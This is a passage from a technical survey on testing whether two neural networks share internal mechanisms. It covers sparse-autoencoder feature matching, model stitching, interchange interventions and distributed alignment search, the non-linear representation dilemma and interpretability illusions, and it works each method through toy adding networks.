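They also tested the method on a planted difference by training two networks to recognise birds and adding small pink squares to some of the images. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the images of one species, the common eider, and on no other images. For the other, it appeared on half the images of every species, so it carried no information about species. The two networks were about equally accurate. The second network's activations did not predict the first network's pink-square concept (the correlation was about 0), but they predicted two of its other concepts well. RSVC can therefore detect one missing feature among shared ones, at least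 when the difference is this stark.

### Three different claims about a match

Saying that two features match can mean that they fire on the same inputs, that they have the same effect on later layers, or that the networks compute them from the same earlier features, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Work | Fire on the same inputs | Have the same effect | Come from the same earlier features |
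|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues; Khosla and Williams | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Paulo and Belrose; Gerasimov and colleagues | Indirectly, from the SAE's weights | Indirectly, from the SAE's weights | Not tested |
| Suvorikova and colleagues | Tested | In theory | Not tested |
| Kondapaneni and colleagues | Tested | Tested inside one network | Not tested |

Correlating activations directly tests whether two features fire on the same inputs, but the match can be partial. Suvorikova and colleagues treat each feature's average squared activation as a quantity of material. They then find the way to move all of it from one dictionary of features to another with the smallest total penalty, where moving material between features that rarely fire together adds a larger penalty. In one pair of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), two features both responded to words such as "mom" and "dad".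 Almost 99% of the first feature's material went to the second, but that made up only about 55% of what the second received, so the second feature seems to respond to the first one's inputs and to others. The penalties also changed with the topic of the test stories.

**Having the same effect.** Features that fire together can still have different effects. P and the version of it that computes a + b − c both have a unit that holds c, and the two units correlate perfectly, but raising c raises one network's output and lowers the other's. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that when the later layers are linear, the similarity of two features' effects equals the similarity of their firing multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers have transformed them. Similar firing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for similar effects.

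The most direct test is in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Karl Li, 2026). Li trained SAEs with different seeds on layers of two image networks. Li removed a feature's contribution from the layer, ran the rest of the network, and recorded the change in output, then did the same with the feature's match in another SAE. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes, summed over all images, was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions.

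Li also compared what the two features add at the layer itself, where the error has a simple formula:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how similarly the features fire, and r is the strength of the second feature's activity relative to the first's. With c = 0.7 and identical firing, the error is at least 0.51 for any r, so a pair that just meets the usual threshold has an error more than twice Li's limit of 0.25. Applying that limit at the layer correctly predicted the result of the full test for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting.

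Li's test compares effects image by image. This matters because a feature's effects can vary with context, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out. But the test covers only pairs of dictionaries for a single network. Kondapaneni and colleagues come closer to a test between networks by replacing a concept's strengths in one network with those predicted from the other. For important concepts, worse predictions changed the first network's outputs more. Their test shows whether the second network has the information the first needs, but not whether the second uses it in the same way.

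Two features can match without being computed from the same earlier features. The output units of P and Q correlate perfectly, and anything that reads them would respond identically, but the two networks compute them from different partial sums. Matching encoder vectors, as Paulo and Belrose do, doesn't settle the question either, because it shows that two features read the same layer in the same way but not how the network produced that layer.

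To test the claim across networks, we would have to trace both features back to their sources and match the sources too. Researchers can already trace features within one network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) builds circuits out of SAE features by scoring those whose activation differs between a normal input and an altered one. Matching is harder because dictionaries are unstable at every layer. If 42% of features had a match at each of two layers, independently, a feature and one given source would both have matches only about 18% of the time, even if the two networks were identical.

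## Feeding one network's activity into another by model stitching

Features that fire together can have different effects, so matching activations doesn't show whether one network could use another's activity. *Model stitching* tests this by joining the early layers of one network, the *sender*, to the later layers of another, the *receiver*, and measuring how well the hybrid does the receiver's task.

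### Building and scoring a hybrid

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train both networks, then freeze their weights.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Keep the sender's layers up to its cut and the receiver's layers after its own.
3. Put a simple map S, the *stitch*, between the two halves, and fit only S.
4. Compare the hybrid with the receiver on new inputs.

Let A(x) be the sender's activity at its cut, B(x) the receiver's activity at its cut, and h the rest of the receiver. The receiver normally outputs h(B(x)), and the hybrid outputs h(S(A(x))). The usual score is a ratio:

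relative accuracy = accuracy of h(S(A(x))) / accuracy of h(B(x))

There are two main ways to fit the stitch. *Task-loss matching* picks the S that minimises the average loss between the hybrid's answer, h(S(A(x))), and the correct answer. *Direct matching* ignores the answers and picks the S that minimises the average size of S(A(x)) − B(x), the difference between the stitched activity and the receiver's own. With a linear S, direct matching is the linear regression used earlier to compare whole layers.

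Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They replaced the first layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with layers from similar networks. Without a map between the two parts, the hybrids got more than 99% of images wrong. They did better with a fitted linear map. When the replacement layers came from a network trained on the same photographs as AlexNet, the error was 43% with the cut after the first layer (the same as AlexNet's own) and 50% with the cut after the fifth. When the layers came from a network trained to recognise places, the error was 65% with the cut after the fifth.

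Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, then used stitching to compare networks more generally. They found that two networks with the same design but different random initializations could be stitched at every layer with little loss in performance, and conjectured that this is true of almost all pairs that standard training produces. They also saw an advantage over CKA, because adding 1,000 useless random units to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitch can discard them. Similarly, P and the version of P with eleven copies of c have a CKA of only 0.60, but the difference between them doesn't affect stitching.

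### Stitching P into Q

For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, Q's middle layer is (1, 5) and P's is (3, 3). Q's output layer adds the two numbers, so it still gives 6 if we feed it P's middle layer activity unchanged. This works for every input, because (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c).

R's output is √2 times its first middle unit, so R outputs 4.24 when it receives (3, 3) unchanged. Without a map, stitching therefore wrongly accepts the pair with different partial sums and wrongly rejects the pair that differs only by a rotation. Allowing linear maps fixes the wrong rejection, but stitching still accepts the pair with different partial sums.

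| Sender's layer → receiver's layer | Output with no map | Output with a task-trained linear map | Variation recovered by direct matching | Output after direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P → R | Wrong | Correct | 100% | Correct |
| P → Q | Correct | Correct | 67% | Correct |
| Network with a + c and b → Q | Correct | Correct | 67% | Correct |
| P's final answer → P's three inputs | Not possible | Correct | 33% | Correct |

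Direct matching again recovers two-thirds of the variation in Q's layer. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, its best estimate of that layer is (1.5, 4.5). The two errors cancel when Q adds the numbers, so the output is still 6. A researcher who used direct matching but scored it by the hybrid's answers would therefore miss the difference between P and Q, which shows up in the remaining gap between the estimated and actual activations.

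A stitch trained on the task only has to give the receiver something it can use. Q gives the same answer for (1, 5), (3, 3), (0, 6) and (1006, −1000), so the task loss is the same for all four, even though Q's own middle layer would never hold the last pair for inputs between 1 and 10. Almudévar and Ortega make this point more generally in terms of usable information. The extra loss under the best available stitch measures how much information about the answer the receiver's layer adds to what the sender's layer supplies, counting only information that the receiver's later layers can use.

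### Successful stitches between unlike layers

In the table's last row, P's final answer, 6, stitches perfectly into P's input layer, for example as (6, 0, 0), because P then adds the three numbers. This looks absurd as a claim of similarity. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found a comparable result in trained networks. They used 16 small image networks of ten to eighteen layers, all more than 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, they stitched every block of layers in the sender to every block in the receiver.

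Hernandez and colleagues found that accuracy was close to 90% whenever the sender's layer was at the same relative depth as the receiver's or deeper, however far apart the two were. They had expected each layer to match only one or two layers at about the same depth. Either late layers keep far more detail about the image than researchers had assumed, or the stitch gives the receiver an unusual input that happens to produce the right answer. They favoured the second explanation, but their test of it was inconclusive. Task-trained stitches usually produced activity further from the receiver's normal activity than directly matched stitches did, but the difference was smaller than they had predicted.

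Balogh and Jelasity (2024) provided stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and ran two checks. The first tested whether a similarity method rates each layer in a network as most similar to itself. The second, from Kornblith and colleagues, tested whether the method matches each layer to the one in the same position in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each method picked the expected layer.

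| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by output | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by the remaining gap | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task-loss matching badly fails the check within a network, which doesn't depend on layers in the same position doing the same job. Some of these failures may be near-ties, since many layers had relative accuracies close to 1, but a score that can't distinguish a layer from a distant one is not much use for comparing layers.

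Balogh and Jelasity also trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the receiver's normal activity from unfamiliar activity. The detectors could usually tell task-trained stitched activity from normal activity, often perfectly, even when the hybrid's accuracy was excellent. In some cases this happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started training from a map that changed nothing. Ordinary training therefore does find solutions like (1006, −1000).

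Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching can tell apart networks that rely on different information. They trained one network to identify handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to identify the background colour while the digit varied. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using pictures in which each digit always had its own colour. At every layer they tested, the hybrid was more accurate than the digit network alone.

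The colour network might have passed on some information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on grey digits, and fitted the stitch on the patches. The hybrid classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer, although no picture contained a digit.

They then replaced the sender with random data. They chose a random point for each class, scattered more random points around it, and stitched these clusters into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two positions, 97% at the third and 100% at the remaining three, compared with the network's 76% on its own photographs. In another test, they stitched a network trained on photographs into one trained to recognise ten bird species from recordings of their songs. The hybrid reached 88% on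 ten classes of photographs when stitched just before the final layer, compared with the receiver's 78% on birdsong. It did worse than the receiver at the five earlier positions.

Smith and colleagues' explanation is that classifiers group inputs of the same class into clusters, and a simple map can carry one set of clusters onto another regardless of what the clusters represent. Accuracy fell when they spread the random points widely enough for the clusters to overlap. They could also stitch a digit classifier to itself so that it labeled each digit as the next one up, and this worked especially well at later layers.

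A defender of stitching could reasonably discount the tests with noise and birdsong, because the experimenters chose which classes to pair, whereas Bansal and colleagues compared networks on a shared task. The first experiment with coloured digits is harder to dismiss, because both networks could do the task on which the stitch was fitted, using different cues.

### Stitches that fail

A failed stitch might be good evidence against a shared mechanism, even if a successful one is only weak evidence for it. Balogh and Jelasity think task-loss matching can be used this way. But a stitch can also fail because training didn't find a good map.

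In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2 into SigLIP2, two large image networks with 24 layers each, after the second layer and tested the hybrid on satellite photographs. When they trained the stitch with the task loss from a random start, accuracy was 25.1%. When they first trained the same stitch between the same networks to reproduce SigLIP2's final features, then continued with the task loss, accuracy rose to 51.7%, close to the 53.5% that a simple classifier got from SigLIP2's own features. Mai and colleagues suggest that the training signal has to pass back through too many frozen layers to guide a randomly initialised stitch.

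Linear direct matching avoids this problem because a formula gives the best map. It can still fail because, like CKA, it gives little weight to low-variance directions, and the receiver may depend heavily on one of them. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found that direct matching ruined accuracy at several layers where task-loss matching worked well. Mai and colleagues found that even a very small gap at an early cut could grow large by the last layer.

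A low score therefore counts as evidence that two layers are incompatible only if a second attempt, with a different starting point or fitting method, also gives a low score.

### Four repairs

A sufficiently flexible stitch could do the task itself, so Bansal and colleagues used only simple maps, such as one linear map applied at every position in an image. As a null comparison, they stitched an untrained, random network into a trained one, and the combined network performed badly, particularly at later layers. Mai and colleagues use a related control, inserting the same stitch into a single network to measure how much the extra layer contributes. This control is worth running because Smith and colleagues raised a network's accuracy just by stitching it to itself.

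These precautions keep the stitch from performing most of the computation, but they don't ensure that the sender's information is the same as the receiver's. Smith and colleagues' random clusters passed the stitching test with the same kind of restricted map, and P and Q pass with no map at all, the tightest possible restriction.

**Stitching in both directions.** One layer may contain all the information in another, plus more. For instance, if we remove P's second middle unit, the reduced network outputs a + b. The complete P stitches into the reduced network without loss, but stitching the other way fails to recover c, because the reduced network's activity lacks it and no map can restore it. Almudévar and Ortega therefore use the lower of the two relative accuracies. In their experiments, the two directions often gave clearly different results.

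This exposes missing information only if the task needs it. P and Q stitch perfectly in both directions. Smith and colleagues also swapped their senders and receivers, and at some layers the digit network improved the colour network's accuracy, just as the colour network had improved the digit network's. That result also counts against Bansal and colleagues' proposal that a gain in accuracy is a sign that the sender has the better representation.

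Direct matching, which fits the stitch to the receiver's own activity, makes the stitch less likely to give the receiver strange inputs. In Balogh and Jelasity's experiments, when direct matching gave high accuracy, the detector also rated the stitched activity as normal. Scoring the match by the remaining gap between the stitched activity and the receiver's own also distinguishes P from Q. However, this score includes differences that don't affect the receiver's output, such as the third of the variation in Q's layer that can't be recovered from P.

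Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, fit the stitch on artificial images. They make each one by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the sender's activity at the cut is almost the same as for a real photograph. The receiver may still respond quite differently to the two images if it relies on features that barely affect the sender's activity there. They fit the stitch using the receiver's own responses to the artificial images as the target, then test the hybrid on ordinary images.

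They tried this with four senders and one receiver trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy with a different random start, a network that learned its features without labels, and a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. The score was the probability that the hybrid and the receiver would assign an image to the same class. With ordinary stitching, all four senders scored high at deep layers. With the artificial images, the scores fell more steeply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and the score of the network that relied on the pixel soon dropped to chance. Smith and colleagues had shown that ordinary stitching misses this kind of difference.

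The artificial images also made it harder for a stitch to learn a shortcut of its own. When Athanasiadis and colleagues added telltale pixels that neither network had seen in training, ordinary stitches learned to use them, but invariance-aware stitches mostly did not. Task-loss stitching had earlier suggested that ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial images (images altered slightly to cause errors) were functionally similar, but invariance-aware stitching found differences between them.

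Its success depends on what the stitch is trained to match. If the stitch learns from the correct labels instead of the receiver's responses, the old problem returns. Athanasiadis and colleagues compared three suitable targets: the receiver's outputs, its activity at the cut, and its activity at every layer from the cut to the one before the output. None was best for every design, and the targets that gave higher similarity scores tended to let through more shortcuts. The experiments covered only image classifiers and had no independent measure of similarity to check the scores against.

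Invariance-aware stitching still doesn't distinguish P from Q if we score it by the output. Swapping the first two inputs changes Q's middle layer and not P's, but Q's answer stays the same, so this difference causes no error in the stitched network's output. To separate the two networks by their answers, we would have to change one partial sum while leaving the rest of the layer alone. Interchange interventions do this, and *Model Alignment Search* (2025), a stricter relative of stitching, does it between networks.

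## Aligning causal variables with interchange interventions

To change one partial sum without changing the rest of a layer, we first have to propose an algorithm that contains that sum, then find the part of the network's activity that represents it.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. It treats both as *causal models*, which are sets of variables with a rule for calculating each variable from others. In the algorithm that P follows, the variables are a, b, c, the partial sum a + b and the answer. In the network, every activation is a variable.

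An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a group of activations, with a function that translates the group's activity into the variable's value. Some activations may belong to no group. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether we intervene first or translate first:

translation of (network after an intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

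*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) breaks this kind of simplification into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging variables into groups, and merging values. An example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the last two. Part of a small network compares two inputs, x and y, using one unit that holds max(0, x − y) and another that holds max(0, y − x). Both units are zero when the inputs are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The alignment merges the two units into a single true-or-false variable, "x equals y", which is false for every unequal pair, however large the difference.

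We usually test an alignment with interchange interventions, in four steps:

1. Run the network on one input, the *base*.
2. Run it on another input, the *source*, and record the activity aligned with the chosen variable.
3. Run the base again, replacing that activity with the recorded activity.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

The recorded activity always comes from a real input, so the algorithm specifies what it should mean. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the answers agree:

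IIA = (base–source pairs with matching answers) / (all base–source pairs tested)

The abstraction holds for swaps of this kind if IIA is 100% across all possible pairs, for every variable and combination of variables. Researchers usually test only a sample and get a lower score, which they have to compare with chance.

### Swapping partial sums in P, Q and R

Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7). If the algorithm adds a and b first, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's gives 9 + 3 = 12. The table shows the results of looking for a + b in each network. The last column gives the IIA over all pairs of triples of whole numbers from 1 to 10.

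| Network and part swapped | Middle layer after the swap | Output (12 required) | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, first unit | (9, 3) | 12 | 100% |
| Q, first unit | (4, 5) | 9 | 10% |
| Q, second unit | (1, 12) | 13 | 6.7% |
| R, first unit | (11.31, 0) | 16 | 10% |
| R, second unit | (4.24, 1.41) | 6 | 6.7% |
| R, the direction that holds a + b | (8.49, 4.24) | 12 | 100% |

Q's output of 13 is wrong for this algorithm but right for one that adds b and c first, since 1 + 12 = 13. Q passes every test of b + c, and P passes every test of a + b.

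No other direction in Q's middle layer would work either. Swapping along any linear subspace changes Q's output by some multiple of the change in a plus some multiple of the change in b + c. The algorithm requires the output to change with b and not with c, but Q's layer contains b and c only as a sum, so both must have the same effect. Non-linear maps can't help, because the sources (4, 5, 7) and (4, 6, 6) both produce (4, 12) in Q, yet the algorithm requires an output of 12 for the first and 13 for the second.

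Swapping single units fails in R because each unit mixes all three numbers. If we first rotate the layer, the base becomes (3, 3) and the source (9, 7), as in P. We then replace the first 3 with 9 and rotate (9, 3) back to (8.49, 4.24), from which R computes 12. Interchange interventions with rotations therefore match P with R and separate both from Q, which neither stitching nor one-to-one matching of units achieved.

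### Distributed alignment search

We could choose R's rotation by hand because we built R. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns a rotation for a trained network. Each swap follows the formula

new h = U⁻¹[(I − D)Uh(base) + DUh(source)]

Here h is the layer's activity, U is the rotation, and D is a table of zeros and ones that selects the dimensions assigned to the variable. I − D selects the others. DAS starts with a random U, makes many swaps, and adjusts U by gradient descent to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed.

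Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm first determines whether each pair matches. In a network with 16 units per layer, DAS found both results in the first hidden layer with an IIA of 100%. A search over groups of single units reached only 60%, where chance is 50%. By the third layer, DAS had also fallen to chance. These figures are the best of three runs, scored on the swaps used for training, so they show that a good alignment exists but not how well it generalizes to new inputs.

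A layer can also get a perfect score without having computed the variable. Suppose a layer holds a, b and c separately. If we assign both a and b to the partial sum and swap them together, the network gives 12, although it hasn't added anything yet. Geiger and colleagues therefore tried to split each learned subspace into parts that hold the individual inputs. The subspace for "the first two objects are equal" didn't split, and the attempt scored 51%. In a second experiment, a BERT language model appeared to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The subspace for entailment did split into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%, so it held the words to be compared rather than the result of comparing them.

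In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS to also learn the size of each subspace, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. They asked Alpaca to say "yes" only if a price lay between two limits, and tested four algorithms that would all do this perfectly.

| Algorithm's intermediate variable | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
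|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | At least 0.85 | About 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | At least 0.85 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two limits | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |

Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, so the first two algorithms fit about as well as its accuracy allows. An IIA of 0.72 is weaker evidence than it might seem on its own, because a random rotation achieves most of that score.

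### Comparing two networks through a written algorithm

To compare two networks with these tests, we can align each network separately to the same algorithm, or we can swap activity directly from one network into the other.

Aligning each network separately with the algorithm shows that P and R both add a and b first, while Q does not. The networks can have different designs and sizes because we compare each one only with the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues made such a comparison in 2021 with an algorithm that works out the logical relation between two sentences phrase by phrase. A BERT model partly matched the algorithm, while an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a sequence in order) showed no such structure. But BERT was right on 88% of the test sentences and the LSTM on only 46%, so their mechanisms may differ only because BERT had learned the task and the LSTM hadn't.

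The result also depends on how much the algorithm specifies. When Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 to add three numbers, an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the complete sum had an IIA of 100% at every layer. They call this algorithm trivial. It specifies only that the layer contains enough information to determine the answer, so P, Q and R would all match it.

Even with a more detailed algorithm, aligning each network with it separately doesn't show that the networks encode a variable in the same way. If one network stores a partial sum as a position on a line and another as a position on a spiral, DAS may find both, but neither network could use the other's representation directly.

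### Swapping activity between networks

*Model Alignment Search* (MAS), by Satchel Grant, tests whether one network can use another's version of a variable. It learns a rotation and a scale factor for each network, which together make up Uᵢ for network i. To send a variable from network j to network i, it makes this swap:

new hᵢ = Uᵢ⁻¹[(I − D)Uᵢhᵢ(base) + DUⱼhⱼ(source)]

This is the DAS formula with the source activity taken from a different network. For example, P's activity on (4, 5, 7) supplies a + b = 9, which replaces a + b = 3 in R's rotated activity on (1, 2, 3). R then outputs 12, as it did when the 9 came from R itself.

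MAS trains all the rotations together. If L(Uᵢ, Uⱼ) is the average error when network i receives activity from network j, the total loss for N networks is

L = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ L(Uᵢ, Uⱼ)

For two networks, this averages four directions: first to second, second to first, and each network to itself. Swaps within a network help its rotation separate information relevant to the variable from everything else. Comparing many networks also takes fewer maps than stitching, because each network needs one map instead of one for every partner.

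Grant reports the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the direction of transfer between the networks that scores lowest. An average could hide a one-way match, in which one network contains all the information required for interventions on the other, but interventions in the opposite direction fail.

Most of the experiments use small networks that count. Each sequence contains up to 20 objects followed by a trigger, and the network must then produce one response symbol per object. Grant compared GRUs, which carry a state from one step to the next, with two-layer transformers, which can access the whole sequence so far at each step. Every network was more than 99.99% accurate.

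MAS transferred the behaviour between GRUs with different random starts, both from the hidden state and from the input embeddings (the numbers that stand for each symbol). RSA gave the embeddings a low score, partly because of the type of correlation Grant used. With a different type, the score was almost at its maximum.

The hidden states of GRUs and transformers were quite similar by CKA and RSA, but MAS transferred little between them. One explanation from earlier research is that these transformers recount the objects at each step, whereas a GRU updates a running count. Overwriting one hidden state therefore changes the GRU's count for the rest of the sequence, but the transformer can return to the original symbols and count again. Comparing activations alone would miss this difference in mechanism. The two designs could still have something in common, since the transformer might represent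 the count in a similar way for a single step.

MAS is also stricter than stitching in how much activity it must transfer. For the counting GRUs, MAS and DAS could compress the relevant activity into as few as four dimensions, while stitching worked almost perfectly through a map with only two. A stitch replaces the receiver's whole layer, so it needs only one state that produces each answer, and it can build that state from activity that the sender doesn't use. MAS has to make the swapped part work with the activity that remains in the receiver.

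In another experiment, each GRU had to respond with the number of objects, that number rounded to the nearest multiple of three, or its remainder after division by four. DAS could separately align each GRU with an algorithm that used a single number variable, but direct swapping with MAS transferred the number less well between GRUs trained on different tasks. This suggests that they encode the number differently. Whether that counts as a difference in mechanism depends on which transformations are permitted. MAS allows only a rotation and a scale factor for each network, and a more flexible map might have translated between the encodings.

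Grant trained only two networks for each version of the task, plus two more for comparisons between networks of the same type. These are enough to show that transfer can fail by a large margin, but too few to show how often it does or to interpret small differences between tasks. A further experiment fine-tuned copies of a DeepSeek language model on toxic or non-toxic text, with three runs of each. Exchanging activity worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. For the non-toxic models, the difference was not significant.

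### Exchanging everything that affects the answer

In many comparisons, Grant puts everything relevant to behaviour into one subspace instead of naming a particular variable, then swaps that subspace and requires the receiver to behave as the sender would have. P and Q pass this version of the test.

The middle layers of both networks contain the total a + b + c along the diagonal, and their outputs depend only on that total. For the source (4, 5, 7), P's total is 16. Q's middle layer for the base (1, 2, 3) is (1, 5), with a total of 6. To raise the total to 16 without changing anything else, we add 5 to each unit. Q's layer becomes (6, 10), and Q outputs 16, as P did for the source. The swap also works from Q to P and within each network, so all four directions have an IIA of 100%. The network that starts by adding a and c passes too, even though we have been using it as the null comparison.

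We can tell the networks apart only when we specify the partial sum a + b as the causal variable. If we put P's a + b into Q's first slot, the layer changes from (1, 5) to (9, 5), and Q outputs 14 instead of the 12 the algorithm requires. This happens because Q's second slot still includes the base input's b, which the new a + b should have replaced. Learning different rotations can't fix this, since no subspace of Q behaves as a + b, even when we swap activity within Q.

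MAS therefore needs a written algorithm to distinguish mechanisms, as much as DAS does. Without one, a high score means the two networks can exchange whatever determines their answers, which may be just the answers themselves.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

The strictness of all these tests depends on the alignment maps we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any reversible map, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

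- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The second assumption rules out Q, whose middle layer has the same values for (4, 5, 7) and (4, 6, 6). But a tiny change to Q satisfies it. If the second unit holds b + 1.01c instead of b + c, and we round the output to the nearest whole number, the network's outputs are unchanged for whole-number inputs from 1 to 10. For the base (1, 2, 3), the layer is now (1, 5.03). We can tell from the hundredths that c is 3, so b must be 2. A non-linear map can therefore recover all three numbers, replace a and b with 4 and 5, and write the result back as (4, 8.03). The network then outputs 12.03, which rounds to 12.

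This altered network passes every test of a + b, though it still adds b and c in its first step. The alignment map, rather than the network, separates b and c. With linear maps, the network still fails because b and c have almost the same effect on it.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA was 100% even for models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover those models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

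In the four-object equality task, non-linear maps also removed the third-layer drop in IIA seen with linear maps. They reached more than 80% IIA with random networks. However, for one algorithm, which just copies the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too small, because the layer did seem to contain the object's identity.

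Suppose we align two networks separately with the same algorithm and both score 100%. If every competent network would score 100% with every algorithm for the task, we can conclude only that both networks are competent. By this criterion, P and Q would share a mechanism, but so would any other pair of competent networks. Direct swaps would have the same problem if we let MAS use such flexible maps.

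Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that early answers required only some mapping from the system's states to the program's. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this requirement was too easy to satisfy, and the debate turned to which mappings to allow.

### Restricting the alignment map

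One reply is to allow only linear maps. This excludes the trick with hundredths and fits the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store information along directions. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy during training, while a sufficiently flexible non-linear map scored almost 100% from the start. But some networks appear to store information non-linearly, which a linear test would miss. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that even these maps may learn part of the task.

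We could instead allow non-linear maps but limit their complexity. As the Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient, so the simplest map that works carries some information about the network. But it is hard to decide where to set the limit. Researchers never settled the same question about probes, which can also become complex enough to compute the quantity they are supposed to read. As a practical safeguard, we can fit the same map to a random network and discount any score that the random network can match. Geiger and colleagues ran this check on DAS and found that even rotations could raise the IIA of random networks if the hidden layer was very large compared with the input.

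A third reply is to test the alignment on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on unseen sentences with names from the training set, but their IIA was low on sentences with new names, so the test inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs. Wu and colleagues' alignments for Alpaca still worked when the instructions and inputs changed, which is a harder test of this sort.

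Testing on new inputs is probably the most useful of these checks, since it requires no assumption about how networks store information. It isn't conclusive, though, because the altered version of Q would pass. The rule that reads c from the hundredths also works for numbers it was never fitted on.

When testing whether two networks share a mechanism, it is therefore reasonable to fix the family of maps before fitting them, use the same family for both networks, and report how a random network scores. Under those conditions, the fact that P and R pass with a rotation while Q fails is evidence about which networks share a mechanism.

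### Illusory subspaces

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that, with a linear map, a swap can change a network's behaviour through a subspace that the network doesn't normally use for that purpose. In this *interpretability illusion*, the subspace combines a direction that varies with the input but has no effect on the output with a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but stays constant on real inputs.

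Suppose one unit holds +1 or −1 depending on some property, and the output ignores it. A second unit is always 0 on real inputs, but the output would respond if it changed. The base input produces activity (−1, 0) and the source input produces (1, 0). If we replace the base's component along the diagonal between the two units with the source's, the base's activity becomes (0, 1). The output changes because the second unit has changed. It would look to a researcher as if the property controls the output, although it never does on real inputs.

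*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a reply from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues that an intervention isn't necessarily wrong just because it uses directions that the output ignores. P supports this reply. Its output depends only on the total, so it ignores the difference between the two middle units. Changing a + b while keeping c fixed changes both the total and the difference. If we banned every intervention that uses an ignored direction, we would have to reject the intervention on P's own partial sum.

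Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a related illusion that doesn't need a dormant direction. A *parasite feature* links a direction that distinguishes inputs with another that the network does use, but for something else. In their example, a language model uses one direction to choose between "is" and "are", and an added inert unit records whether the subject is a man or a woman. A map that mixes the two directions can make it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural. In experiments, DAS with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations found parasite features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

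We can give Q a parasite feature by adding an idle third unit that holds 10b. The layer is then (1, 5, 20) for the base (1, 2, 3) and (4, 12, 50) for the source (4, 5, 7). The first unit plus a tenth of the third equals a + b. If we use only a rotation to isolate that direction and replace the base's component along it with the source's, the base layer becomes about (6.94, 5, 20.59). The output is the sum of the first two units, 11.94, which rounds to the required 12. This works for every base-source pair with inputs from 1 to 10, so the IIA is 100%.

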